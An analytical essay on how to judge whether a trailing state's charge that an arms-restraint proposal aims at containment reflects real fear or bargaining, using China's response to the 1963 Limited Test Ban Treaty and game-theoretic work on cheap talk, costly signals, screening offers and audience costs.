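# Fear or bargaining? How to read a trailing state's charge that a restraint proposal is containment

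## What does it mean to call a charge of containment sincere?

When a state that leads in some weapon or technology proposes that everyone limit it, the states behind often answer that the limit would keep them behind, and that the leader knows it. China made this charge against the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, agreeing to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground. China, which was building a bomb but had not yet tested one, refused to join. By mid-August Peking Radio was calling the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". On 15 August the State Department replied, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, that this was "clearly another propaganda attempt" to obscure China's own denunciation of the treaty, which it called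 "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone".

The trailing state, here China, is the one behind in the weapon or technology that a proposal would limit, and the leading state is the one ahead. A restraint proposal is an offer for rivals to limit or slow a weapon or technology, or to open it to inspection. A containment charge is the claim that the proposal's sponsors intend it to keep the trailing state behind. In autumn 2026 China objected in much the same way to American calls to slow the development of artificial intelligence, which again raised the question of whether such charges are sincere.

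A charge of containment is sincere if those who decide for the state believe that the proposal would lock in their inferiority or that its sponsors designed it to do so. A newspaper editor in Beijing may have dreaded the treaty, and a physicist at the test site may have thought it harmless, but neither opinion settles what Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, thought. A charge is bargaining rhetoric if the state voices it for its effect on others, whether or not the speaker believes it. A charge can be both, because a frightened leader may also notice that voicing the fear gets results.

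### Accuracy, belief and use

In its reply, the State Department mixed separate questions. It called the broadcast propaganda, which concerns why Beijing made it, and denied collusion, which concerns whether the charge was true. A charge can be both true and propaganda, and neither claim bears on whether the Chinese leaders believed it.

Whether the charge is accurate depends on both what the proposal would do and what its sponsors wanted it to do. The 1963 record is mixed on the first question. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that underground testing cost more and that China went on to test in the atmosphere for years, so signing would have been a real burden. The three sponsors had held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 alone. Zhou argued that they were giving up something they no longer needed. The American Joint Chiefs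 of Staff would not have agreed, because they had insisted in April 1963 that only testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would stop a newcomer, who could develop a weapon underground, but thought it worth trying. China stayed out of the treaty and exploded its first device on 16 October 1964.

On motive, the Chinese charge was closer to the truth than the American denial. Burr and Montford describe China's nuclear ambitions as a central consideration in Kennedy's drive for a test ban, and report that senior officials thought a treaty with Moscow was the best way to curb the Chinese project or at least isolate Beijing. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, Burr and Richelson (2001) published a summary of a Joint Chiefs study written after a Pentagon official asked how the United States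 might "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. On 21 June 1963, at a White House meeting on the coming Moscow talks, William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that if Washington and Moscow could act together, China could be dealt with, even if that took "an accidental drop on their facilities". The quotation comes from the diary of the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts that the government's published edition of the entry omitted the remark, which became public only after a new declassification review.

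The charge still went too far in places. Kennedy also wanted to respond to worldwide opposition to testing, and he worried about a world of 15 to 25 nuclear states, of which China would be only one. Wang (2020) examines whether his officials also hoped to widen the rift between Moscow and Beijing, and finds the question perplexing. Washington sought more collusion with Moscow than it got. When the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, raised the Chinese nuclear programme with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, Khrushchev would not even say he was worried.

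The Chinese leaders had no access to that diary. They could have been right by luck or out of habitual suspicion, so the truth of a charge is weak evidence that the speaker believes it. It is still some evidence, because a government with such an aim tends to leave traces its rival can notice. An American analyst who did not know about the Joint Chiefs' study would have found the Chinese charge more far-fetched than it was, and might have wrongly concluded that nobody in Beijing could seriously believe it.

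The broadcast cannot establish belief because it was cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when false as when true. Private records, meaning cables, minutes, directives and letters not written for publication, look more promising. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, repeated the charge in private on 12 August 1963, telling Pakistan's ambassador, N. A. M. Raza, that "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us". But in the same conversation he asked Pakistan to help in "exposing the fraud" and said he hoped it would not sign, or would sign only with conditions. He would have spoken this way to an envoy he was lobbying whether he believed the charge or merely found it useful. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under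 one explanation than the other, must therefore be close to one.

Somewhat better evidence of sincerity comes from private memoranda that Beijing sent to its Soviet ally before the signing. According to a paper in the Wilson Center's archive, Beijing sent a series of these while the Soviet government was still considering the draft treaty, telling it not to commit China to refrain from making nuclear weapons. Even this evidence is inconclusive, because Mao's government had decided in the mid-1950s to build a bomb and would have objected to a test ban whether or not it thought the ban was a plot.

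About use there is little to argue over, since the lobbying of Pakistan is use by any standard. Belief and use, then, are separate facts, and all four combinations can occur:

| | The leaders use the charge | The leaders do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| They believe it | Exploited fear: Chen Yi tells Pakistan that the treaty targets China and asks for help against it | Silent fear: Khrushchev worries that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, and complains of spies instead |
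| They do not believe it | Feigned fear: leaders see no danger in a proposal and hope that complaining will win them something | No charge: leaders may still refuse the proposal, for other reasons |

Placing Chen Yi in the top row is a reasonable judgement. Khrushchev's case rests on his own later testimony. He had told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, as Burr and Montford quote them, he said he opposed inspections because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A trailing state has an obvious motive to hide that kind of fear, and an analyst who counts only the fears that governments announce will miss it.

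### Three explanations and two complications

The usual explanations for a containment charge are that the state really feels threatened, that it wants leverage for concessions, or that it is speaking to an audience at home. A 1990 American intelligence review of Soviet alarm in 1983 considered nearly the same three.

A charge of containment is sincere if the leaders making it believe the proposal would leave them weaker for good. Such leaders would probably be able to name the harm, as Chen Yi did when he spoke to Raza, Pakistan's ambassador. He said that once the treaty made underground testing legitimate, the Americans and Soviets would have a monopoly, and that the United States might also give nuclear weapons to India. This detail is limited evidence of sincerity, because Raza wanted to hear about India. He replied that Pakistan's leaders spent "all day and night" worrying about it.

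If the charge is leverage, the trailing state makes it to get something in return for its consent, either better terms in the agreement or something unrelated to it. China did answer the treaty with a counter-offer. On 31 July 1963, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, the government called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and for a world conference of heads of government. This was a poor opening bid, since no nuclear power was going to accept it. Leverage would be easier to believe if Beijing had asked for something Washington could grant. When Chen did list what the United States would have to do to improve relations (return Taiwan, restore China's rights in the United Nations, end the economic blockade, withdraw the bases), he tied none of it to the test ban.

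Leaders may speak to a home audience, whether the public, the party or the army, to look resolute or to explain a hardship. Once they have taken a public position, they may find it hard to abandon because of the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. A chronology in the CIA's *Bi-Weekly Propaganda Guidance* (1963) records that from 3 August the *People's Daily* and China's other major papers gave their main attention to the battle with the "Soviet leaders" and cited "world-wide" support for China. That is good evidence that the regime wanted its own people to see the treaty as a Soviet betrayal, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the regime saw it that way.

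One complication that does not fit neatly under any of these is speech to third countries. On 5 September 1963 Zhou told a Kenyan delegation that the treaty "merely binds the hands and feet of our peace-loving countries and peoples", while the nuclear powers stay free to blackmail the weak, above all in Asia, Africa and Latin America (*Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation*, 1963, Wilson Center). Zhou was competing for the good opinion of governments that had to choose whether to sign. He was asking nothing of Washington, and few people in China would hear of the talk. The United States was competing too. Burr and Richelson show that a year earlier the State Department had approved a campaign to influence world opinion, particularly in Asia, about a Chinese bomb, with the CIA preparing material for foreign newspapers to print without naming the source.

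The other complication is that a government's belief can come from its own propaganda or ideology. When Raza suggested that the United States might really want to move closer to China, Zhou dismissed it as a tactic for squeezing the Soviets: the "imperialist United States", he said, "could not possibly be genuinely amicable". He may well have believed this. If so, his belief came from a theory of what imperialists are, not from any particular treaty. Repetition can also strengthen belief. Officials who hear a line every day, and whose careers depend on reporting in its terms, pass up the evidence that supports it. The image of bound hands and feet appears in the broadcast of August 1963, in Zhou's talk with the Kenyans in September, and in the government's announcement of its first nuclear test (1964, Wilson Center translation). An analyst cannot tell from the wording alone whether this was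 conviction or a script, and after a year of use it may have been both. Such belief still counts as sincere fear under the definition above, but the leading state will find it much harder to change, because officials who hold the theory can dismiss friendly acts in advance.

### What hangs on the answer

A sincere fear can be about a proposal's effect or about its author's motive. In 1963 Beijing voiced both. Chen's complaint about underground testing was about the treaty's effect, and it would have had some force even if Kennedy had wished China well. The Chinese broadcast of 29 July, reported in NZPA's *'Nuclear Blackmail'*, was about motive. It claimed that the United States had negotiated the treaty only because it wanted to continue its nuclear blackmail.

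Whether someone fears a proposal's effect or suspects its motive decides what sort of reassurance could work. Someone who fears the effect needs different terms, because warm words don't change the terms. Someone who suspects the motive will look for a trap in the new terms too. To reassure him, the leading state needs a costly signal, an act or statement that would be worthwhile for a sincere sender but not for an insincere one, such as accepting a limit that hurts the leader more than the follower. The State Department's spokesman answered only the suspicion of motive, and only with cheap talk. When a reporter asked him whether the treaty would let the United States give France nuclear weapons or secrets, he avoided a direct answer, although help for America's allies was one of the effects Zhou complained of to the Kenyans.

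Each of the three explanations calls for a different response. If the trailing state is afraid, the leading state should change the terms or prove its good faith. If the trailing state wants leverage, the leading state can make concessions or refuse. If the trailing state's leaders are speaking to people at home, they need quiet talks and a way to accept without seeming to give in, and new terms won't help. A leading state that cannot tell which explanation is right may try a screening offer, a choice of terms designed so that a fearful state and a bargaining state would choose differently. When leaders exploit a real fear, one remedy is unlikely to be enough, because the charge remains useful to them after the fear has gone.

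This scheme tends to hide cases in which the trailing state is afraid and is right to be. In the summer of 1963, Kennedy could not have honestly reassured Beijing about his motives without giving up one of them, which was to slow or stop the Chinese bomb. Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council was arguing that year that a nuclear China might prove less reckless than officials feared, which would have been a reason to give up that aim.

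A leading state can misread the charge by dismissing a real fear or by making concessions to a feigned one. If it dismisses a real fear as propaganda, the trailing state takes that as confirmation and builds faster, or walks away from an agreement it might have accepted on other terms. If it gives up inspections, say, or a military advantage to soothe a worry that nobody had, it loses something for nothing and teaches the other side that complaining wins concessions. How much harm either mistake does depends on whether the fear affects the trailing state's conduct. In 1963 it probably did not, since Mao had settled on a bomb long before the treaty, and the spokesman's brusqueness may have done Washington very little harm. Where conduct does depend on the fear, the damage is hard to undo, because it is difficult to reverse either a concession in a ratified treaty or a frightened rival's weapons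 buildup.

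## Why do a rival's words alone not settle the question, and what could?

A government can't find out whether a containment charge is sincere by asking, because it would get the same answer either way. Suppose a leading state is willing to soften its proposal for a rival that is truly afraid. Any trailing state would benefit from softer terms, such as a longer deadline or an exemption for work already under way, and it loses nothing by saying it is afraid. If saying so is enough to win those terms, every trailing state will say it, and the leading state will learn nothing from the charge. Once the leading state realises this, it will stop softening its proposal, even for a rival that is truly afraid.

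Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a version of this for military crises. In his model, state A decides how much to seize from state B without knowing how willing B is to fight. B can first announce anything it likes. If some announcement would lead A to seize less, B does best to make it however willing it is to fight, so A learns nothing from it. Unless A chooses at random how much to seize, it seizes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

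His example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Berlin's ambassador on 21 July that his government could not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. He meant it, and Russia did fight. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have given it even if it had no intention of fighting.

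The states Fearon describes exaggerate their willingness to fight, but a trailing state exaggerates its fear. Admitting fear usually means admitting weakness, and Fearon notes that states sometimes hide their capabilities because revealing them would leave them vulnerable. A claim of fear could therefore be risky to make, and so more believable. But a state that charges containment largely avoids this risk, because it can dwell on its rival's ambition and say little about its own weakness. Khrushchev did this when he complained of Western spies and kept quiet about what inspectors would have found.

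### When talk can still inform

Words alone can sometimes be believed. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company hiring a woman named Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. She knows her own ability, but the company doesn't. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can check her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the company learns nothing.

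A containment charge is weak evidence of fear when the only possible response is a general concession, which the trailing state would want whether it is afraid or bargaining. The charge is better evidence when the leading state asks which clause is the problem and makes clear that it will change only one. A state that fears a particular clause will want to name that clause, because naming another would waste the change.

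In most negotiations, the two sides' interests overlap but not completely. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation with a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender reports. In equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possibilities into bands and reveals only which band contains the truth.

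Suppose fear runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely at the outset, and the leading state wants to soften its terms in proportion to the trailing state's fear. The trailing state would like a response 0.1 higher than its fear warrants. It cannot credibly report its exact fear, because the leading state knows it would exaggerate. But two words can still be informative if "concerned" means a fear below 0.3 and "alarmed" means a fear above it. On hearing "concerned", the leading state responds with the average of that range, 0.15, and on hearing "alarmed", it responds with 0.65. A state with a fear of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so either word suits it equally. A less frightened state wants a response closer to 0.15 and a more frightened one wants a response closer to 0.65, so each chooses the honest word.

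If the trailing state wants a response that is higher than the truth by b, the line between its low and high messages falls at 0.5 − 2b. That line reaches zero at b = 0.25, and for any b at or above that value, the state's words carry no information.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. Laboratory subjects behave roughly as it predicts. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged.

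How much weight a containment charge deserves therefore depends on how far apart the two sides' interests are. On the terms of the proposal, they are probably too far apart for talk to help, because a trailing state generally wants the terms softened as much as possible. They may be much closer on matters such as avoiding an accidental war, so a private warning about them deserves more attention.

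A reputation for honesty can also make a state's charge more believable. Fearon acknowledges that his result changes when states expect to deal with each other often enough in similar situations. A government that calls every proposal containment and then signs most of them unchanged is unlikely to be believed the next time. One that has rarely objected, and has refused to sign when it did, would put its reputation at risk by raising a false alarm.

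Words may also be credible because they could provoke the listener. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, recounts that when the Tsar was considering war on Austria in the 1870s, he expected Germany to guarantee its neutrality. Bismarck's government declined, and the Tsar was openly disturbed for days. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, Russia dropped the idea because Bismarck had warned that Germany would not allow a death-blow against Austria. The warning was only words, but Bismarck had little reason to upset a friendly power unless he meant it. A containment charge is somewhat credible for the same reason if making it could end a negotiation the trailing state values. If the leading state is already hostile, the trailing state has less to lose, so the charge is weaker evidence that it is sincere.

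A listener can also learn more from several informed speakers than from one. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a result by the economist Battaglini that full revelation is possible when there is more than one speaker and more than one issue in dispute, though never on a single issue. Two ministries following the same brief would count as one speaker.

Farrell and Rabin point out that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality. If a listener ignores everything, the speaker might as well babble, and if the speaker babbles, the listener is right to ignore it. They find this absurd as a description of people who share a language, since in practice people start from the usual meaning of the words and ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" An analyst can ask the same about a containment charge, but the question usually has several good answers,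 so he needs evidence other than the charge.

### Signals, indices and costs

Economists call this kind of situation a signalling game. One player knows something the other doesn't, and the other tries to infer it from what the first does. According to *Signaling Games* (2007), research on these games began in the 1970s with Spence's model of education, in which able people prove their ability by studying longer than less able people would find worthwhile.

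In international politics, Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that an actor can signal its intentions with little sacrifice, but an index is behaviour that requires too much sacrifice, or is too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. A speech about encirclement is a signal, while a government's budget is closer to an index because money spent on shelters is not available for factories. But indices are not fully reliable, because a government that knows its rival is watching them has a reason to manipulate them.

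Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that it is easier to prove a true statement than a false one, since a healthy man can produce a doctor's report and an honest man can produce audited accounts. A fearful state might likewise show its rival internal studies of the harm it expects from the proposal. But such studies are often secret because they reveal the state's weaknesses, and they are convincing for the same reason.

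*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to be believed. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and bears the expense whatever happens afterwards. He ties his hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he doesn't follow through, usually through audience costs. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

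Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation both costs money and improves a state's chances if war comes, and real acts tend to combine these effects. When his model includes both, bluffing becomes possible again.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal, which the table illustrates for a trailing state that wants to show it will resist a restraint proposal.

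| | The cost falls whatever happens | The cost depends on follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: it moves its laboratories underground | Reducible cost: it buys materials for a crash programme, which repay the expense only if it goes ahead |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: it commits itself to years of running a second, duplicate plant | Tied hands: its leader swears in public never to sign |

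In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only signals with reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

This literature is mostly about whether a state will fight, and an action that proves determination does not necessarily prove fear. A trailing state might start a crash programme because it fears being locked into second place, or because it wants to come first. China's bomb programme was very expensive, but it began before the test ban, so it is poor evidence that Beijing feared the treaty.

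So the size of the sacrifice matters less than how differently it affects a frightened state and an unfrightened one. Fearon sets the same requirement for signals of resolve, which must be something that a less resolved state "might not wish to send". A signal of fear must be something a less frightened state would not want to do.

### Updating on a charge and on a precaution

Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.40 probability that the trailing state is afraid, 0.35 that it wants leverage and 0.25 that its leaders are speaking to people at home. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The state then publicly calls a restraint proposal containment. The analyst estimates a 0.90 probability that it would do so under each of the three motives.

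To update, she multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the charge under that explanation, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For fear, 0.40 × 0.9 is 0.36. The total across all three explanations is 0.90, and 0.36 divided by 0.90 is 0.40, which is where she started. The other two probabilities are also unchanged, because the charge was equally likely under all three explanations. Silence would have changed nothing either, since its probability was 0.1 under each.

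Later she learns that the trailing state has secretly taken an expensive precaution, such as building a duplicate of its main laboratory inside a mountain without telling foreigners or its own public. She thinks a frightened state would do this with probability 0.60. She puts the probability at 0.15 for a state seeking leverage, since a precaution nobody knows about can't influence anyone, and at 0.10 for a regime playing to a home audience, which has even less reason to hide the work from that audience.

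| Explanation | Starting probability | After the public charge | Probability × likelihood of the precaution | After the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.2400 | 0.756 |
| Leverage | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525 | 0.165 |
| Home audience | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0250 | 0.079 |

The products add up to 0.3175, and 0.24 divided by 0.3175 is about 0.76. She now thinks fear is about three times as likely as the other two explanations combined.

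The likelihood ratios determine how much the evidence shifts her odds. The precaution is four times as probable under fear as under leverage (0.60 against 0.15), so she multiplies her prior odds of fear over leverage by four. They rise from 0.40 to 0.35, or about 1.14 to one, to about 4.6 to one. The precaution is six times as probable under fear as under the home-audience explanation. For the public charge both ratios are one, so it leaves her odds unchanged. Evidence can be rare under every explanation and still count heavily. If the three likelihoods had been 0.06, 0.015 and 0.01, she would have ended up at the same 0.76.

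The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines information in much the same way. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that a signal carries information about some part of the world by changing the probabilities of that part's possible states.

The result is only as good as the likelihoods, and their weak point is the assumption that the tunnelling was secret. If the trailing state guessed that its rival's satellites would spot it, the tunnelling could be meant as a message. Suppose she therefore raises to 0.45 the probability that a state seeking leverage would tunnel. The probability of fear then falls from 0.76 to 0.57. A document that reaches her through a convenient leak needs the same discount.

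She should also lower her probability of fear if she looks for a precaution and finds none. It drops to 0.23 if her search was certain to find any precaution that existed, and to 0.33 if it would have found only half of them. Analysts tend to forget this because an empty search rarely feels like evidence.

### Offering a choice

A leading state can produce evidence, rather than wait for it to turn up, by making a screening offer. In the simplest kind, the trailing state may choose either reassurance about the proposal itself (R) or an unrelated side payment such as a trade concession (S), but not both.

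| | Value of R (reassurance) | Value of S (side payment) |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful state | 10 | 4 |
| Bargaining state | 3 | 8 |

The test works if the fearful state prefers R to S, the bargaining state prefers S to R, and each prefers its option to walking away. Here the fearful state values R at 10 and S at 4, while the bargaining state values S at 8 and R at 3. The last condition also holds if refusal is worth nothing to either. The leading state can then tell from the choice which kind of rival it faces, although neither kind wants to reveal it.

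The first way to spoil the test is to choose the wrong R. Suppose the leading state offers a right to catch up, under which the trailing state may keep building until it draws level. A frightened state would value that at 10, but a bargaining state would want it nearly as much, say at 9, because parity in an important technology is useful even to a state that isn't afraid. Since 9 is more than 8, both choose R. The leading state still can't tell which kind of rival it faces, and it may have given up its lead to one that was never afraid.

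It can also spoil the test by making S too generous. If it triples the side payment, the fearful state values the payment at 12 and the bargaining state values it at 24, so both take S. The fearful state does so only because 12 is more than the 10 it would get from reassurance, but an observer would wrongly conclude that it had never been afraid. Its fear remains and is likely to come up again at the next negotiation.

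The size of S therefore has to stay within limits. If the leading state multiplies the original payment by k, the fearful state values it at 4k and the bargaining state at 8k. The fearful state chooses R only while 4k is less than 10, so k must be below 2.5. The bargaining state chooses S only if 8k is more than 3, so k must be above 0.375. If the right to catch up replaces the original R, the lower limit rises to 1.125, because 8k must then exceed 9. A larger payment could therefore make the test work again, but it would cost the leading state more, and the leading state would have to choose a payment within a narrower range without knowing the rival's true values.

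The rival may also recognise the offer as a test. A state that chooses S reveals that it was using its alarm to bargain, and it may expect this to weaken its position in later negotiations. If it puts that loss at more than 5, S is worth less than 3 to it, and it will choose R to keep up the pretence. The leading state can reduce this problem by making the offer privately, or by describing the two options without saying that one is meant for frightened states. A government that is speaking to a domestic audience fits neither row of the table. It may reject both options in public, or take whichever looks better at home.

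R should be something a frightened state wants badly and a merely greedy one has little use for. Three candidates come up often, and I think they differ more than people usually acknowledge.

Inspection of the leading state is a good test of whether a trailing state's fear is real if the inspectors learn only whether the leader is keeping to the limits. A frightened state would value that knowledge, while a state that isn't worried would gain little from it. If the visits also expose designs and methods, both kinds of state will want them, because inspections would help them catch up.

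Offering a right of exit also helps distinguish fear from bargaining, if the trailing state may leave only after the leader breaks the terms. Such a right limits the damage a frightened state could suffer, but it is worth little to a state that expects no breach. An unconditional right to leave is less useful, because a bargaining state can threaten to use it whenever it wants something.

Matching limits are the worst of the three as a test of whether a rival is frightened or bargaining, though they may be the best in other ways. Any rival is glad to see the leader held back, so a bargaining state will probably want matching limits almost as much as a frightened one. They are better evidence about the leader than about the rival.

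Even with well-chosen options, a state's choice is only evidence of its motive, because governments misjudge their interests and cabinets disagree. If a frightened state would choose R eight times in ten and a bargaining state two times in ten, the likelihood ratio is four, the same as for the secret laboratory.

### Reassuring a state that distrusts the author

A trailing state likewise can't tell whether the leader's friendly words are sincere. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is the standard account of how one state can reassure another under these conditions. Kydd distinguishes states that prefer to cooperate if the other side does too from states that prefer to exploit a partner's cooperation. Two cooperative states can become rivals because each suspects the other is an exploiter. To escape the rivalry, one of them can make a concession that an exploiter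 would lose too much by imitating.

A concession has to be the right size to show whether the leading state is honest. Suppose that winning the rival's trust is worth 5 to the leader. By giving up a weapon, the leader loses 2 if it means to keep the agreement, and 7 if it means to exploit its lead, because it is giving up the means of doing so. Only an honest leader will make the concession, so the rival can tell which kind it faces. If an exploiter would lose only 4, it will make the concession too and take advantage of the rival's trust later. If an honest leader would lose 6, because the rival might itself be an exploiter and take advantage, neither kind will make it.

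Matching limits could help settle the question, because a limit that hurts the leader more than the follower is difficult to explain as a trick. A formal institution can strengthen the offer, since joining one may both commit a state and require it to give something up. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) describes these as two of the main ways institutions influence what states do. The method only works for a leader with honest intentions, which is why Kennedy could not have used it on Beijing in 1963.

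The serious objection to screening is that a frightened state may refuse a good offer because of who made it. Screening assumes that the trailing state values the options roughly as the leading state intended. A state that thinks the proposal is a trap may believe that the inspections are staged, or that the exit clause has a flaw its lawyers haven't found. If so, R is worth far less to it than 10. If it discounts R by more than 60 per cent, it will prefer S, and the most frightened state will pick the option meant for the bargainer. It may be more willing to accept S because a cash payment requires little trust.

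Snyder's summary of Jervis's work gives good reason to expect this. Decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how much of the harm their opponents cause is intended, and underestimate how much an opponent is reacting to something they did themselves. A costly concession might therefore look to them like a ploy. In an abstract published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and attend to less costly but more vivid information, such as a personal impression.

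This makes a refusal weaker evidence against fear. Suppose, with the same starting probabilities, that a state seeking leverage would refuse a particular offer of reassurance with probability 0.6, and one speaking to a home audience with probability 0.8. If a frightened state would refuse with probability 0.1, a refusal lowers the probability that the state is frightened from 0.40 to 0.09. If distrust raises a frightened state's chance of refusing to 0.5, the same refusal lowers it only to 0.33. An analyst who ignores distrust will treat a rejected offer as proof of bad faith when it is only weak evidence.

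The leading state can make offers that require less trust. It could let the trailing state's inspectors in before asking for anything, or ask a government that both sides respect to propose the terms as its own. It could also invite the trailing state to write its own version of the clause that frightens it. A state that refuses to write it may still be frightened, but it has given up one of the better excuses for rejecting the proposal.

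## Does speaking to a home audience make the charge more or less believable?

An audience cost can make a public charge of containment more believable, because the leader would lose support at home by dropping it. But a leader who wants concessions gains by appearing unable to back down, so the same cost can also make the charge less believable.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) gives a reason to believe a leader who makes the charge to a home audience. It models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation has lasted, the more a leader suffers at home for backing down. A leader who cares little about the dispute won't let that penalty build up, so staying in is some evidence of how far a leader would go. In the model, military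 strength and the two sides' known interests have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun. The side with the weaker domestic audience is more likely to give way. On this view, a leader who calls a treaty a trap in front of a party that would punish him for signing it probably doesn't expect to sign.

The same pressure is also a reason to doubt the charge. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreigners at one table and with his own ministries, legislators and interest groups at another. His term for the range of deals the home side would ratify is the win-set. A narrow win-set can wreck an agreement, but it can also get the leader better terms. Suppose the leading state wants 40 inspections a year and would settle for 10, and the trailing state's leader would accept 30. If his party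 will accept no more than 15, the leading state can get no more than 15. The trailing state's leader therefore has a reason to say that his party's limit is 15 when it is really 30, or to make speeches until it becomes 15.

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot concede is in a strong position. Putnam gives an example from the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when American officials strengthened their position by truthfully warning the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

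He also tells how West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, refused to stimulate his economy until he agreed to do so at the Bonn summit of 1978. Schmidt's closest advisers suspected that his reluctance was mostly for show, and that he had let himself be pushed into a policy he favoured but could not easily have carried against opposition at home without the summit.

### Hard to abandon, whatever the reason

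An audience cost can show that a position is hard to abandon without showing that the fear behind it is real. In an example with illustrative figures, a trailing state can sign a proposal or refuse it, and refusing is worth 0. A fearful leader values signing at −3. A bargaining leader sees no danger in the proposal and values signing at 4, or at 7 if the leading state softens it first. Both leaders denounce the proposal as containment, and each would then incur an audience cost of 6 for signing it unchanged.

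Signing is now worth −9 to the fearful leader and −2 to the bargaining one, so both refuse. An analyst who reads the editorials and concludes that the leader cannot back down is right in both cases, although only one leader is afraid. The bargaining leader put himself in this position, and he hopes the leading state will offer a softer draft that he can present at home as a victory.

The audience cost is more informative about the earlier decision to speak. The fearful leader risks nothing by speaking, since he would have refused anyway. The bargaining leader gives up a deal worth 4 for a chance at one worth 7. If the leading state gives way with probability p, he gains from speaking only when 7p is more than 4, so p must be above about 0.57. A charge made against a government that rarely gives way is therefore better evidence that the speaker would refuse.

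He is more willing to speak out when backing down afterward would hurt him less. If signing after the speech would lower his payoff by 3, he could still sign the unchanged draft and get 1, so he speaks out whenever p is above 0.5. If it would lower his payoff by 1, he speaks out whenever p is above 0.25. If it would not lower his payoff at all, any chance of softer terms is enough, and the charge is cheap talk again.

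At most, the charge shows that the leader dislikes the proposal. He may fear permanent inferiority or hope to come first, and either motive could also explain a crash weapons programme.

### Whether publics punish retreat

The argument also depends on people at home punishing a leader for the retreat itself. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such punishment in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They distinguish it from the unpopularity that any weak policy brings. A public that wanted war from the start may turn on a leader who avoids one, whether or not he had made a threat.

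The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest case. On 30 October Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to let their troops occupy positions along the canal, which President Nasser had nationalised in July. When Nasser refused, they bombed his airfields, landed a small force and then, under American financial pressure, accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. Neither public appears to have punished its leader for the empty ultimatum. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of the British public agreed with the prime minister, Anthony Eden, on the Middle East. In December 53 per cent thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34 per cent wanted the operation to go on. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority in 1959. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent in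 March 1957.

Snyder and Borghard attribute this to what voters had wanted beforehand. In September, 49 per cent of the British disapproved of giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 per cent approved, so most people were relieved when Eden failed to carry it out.

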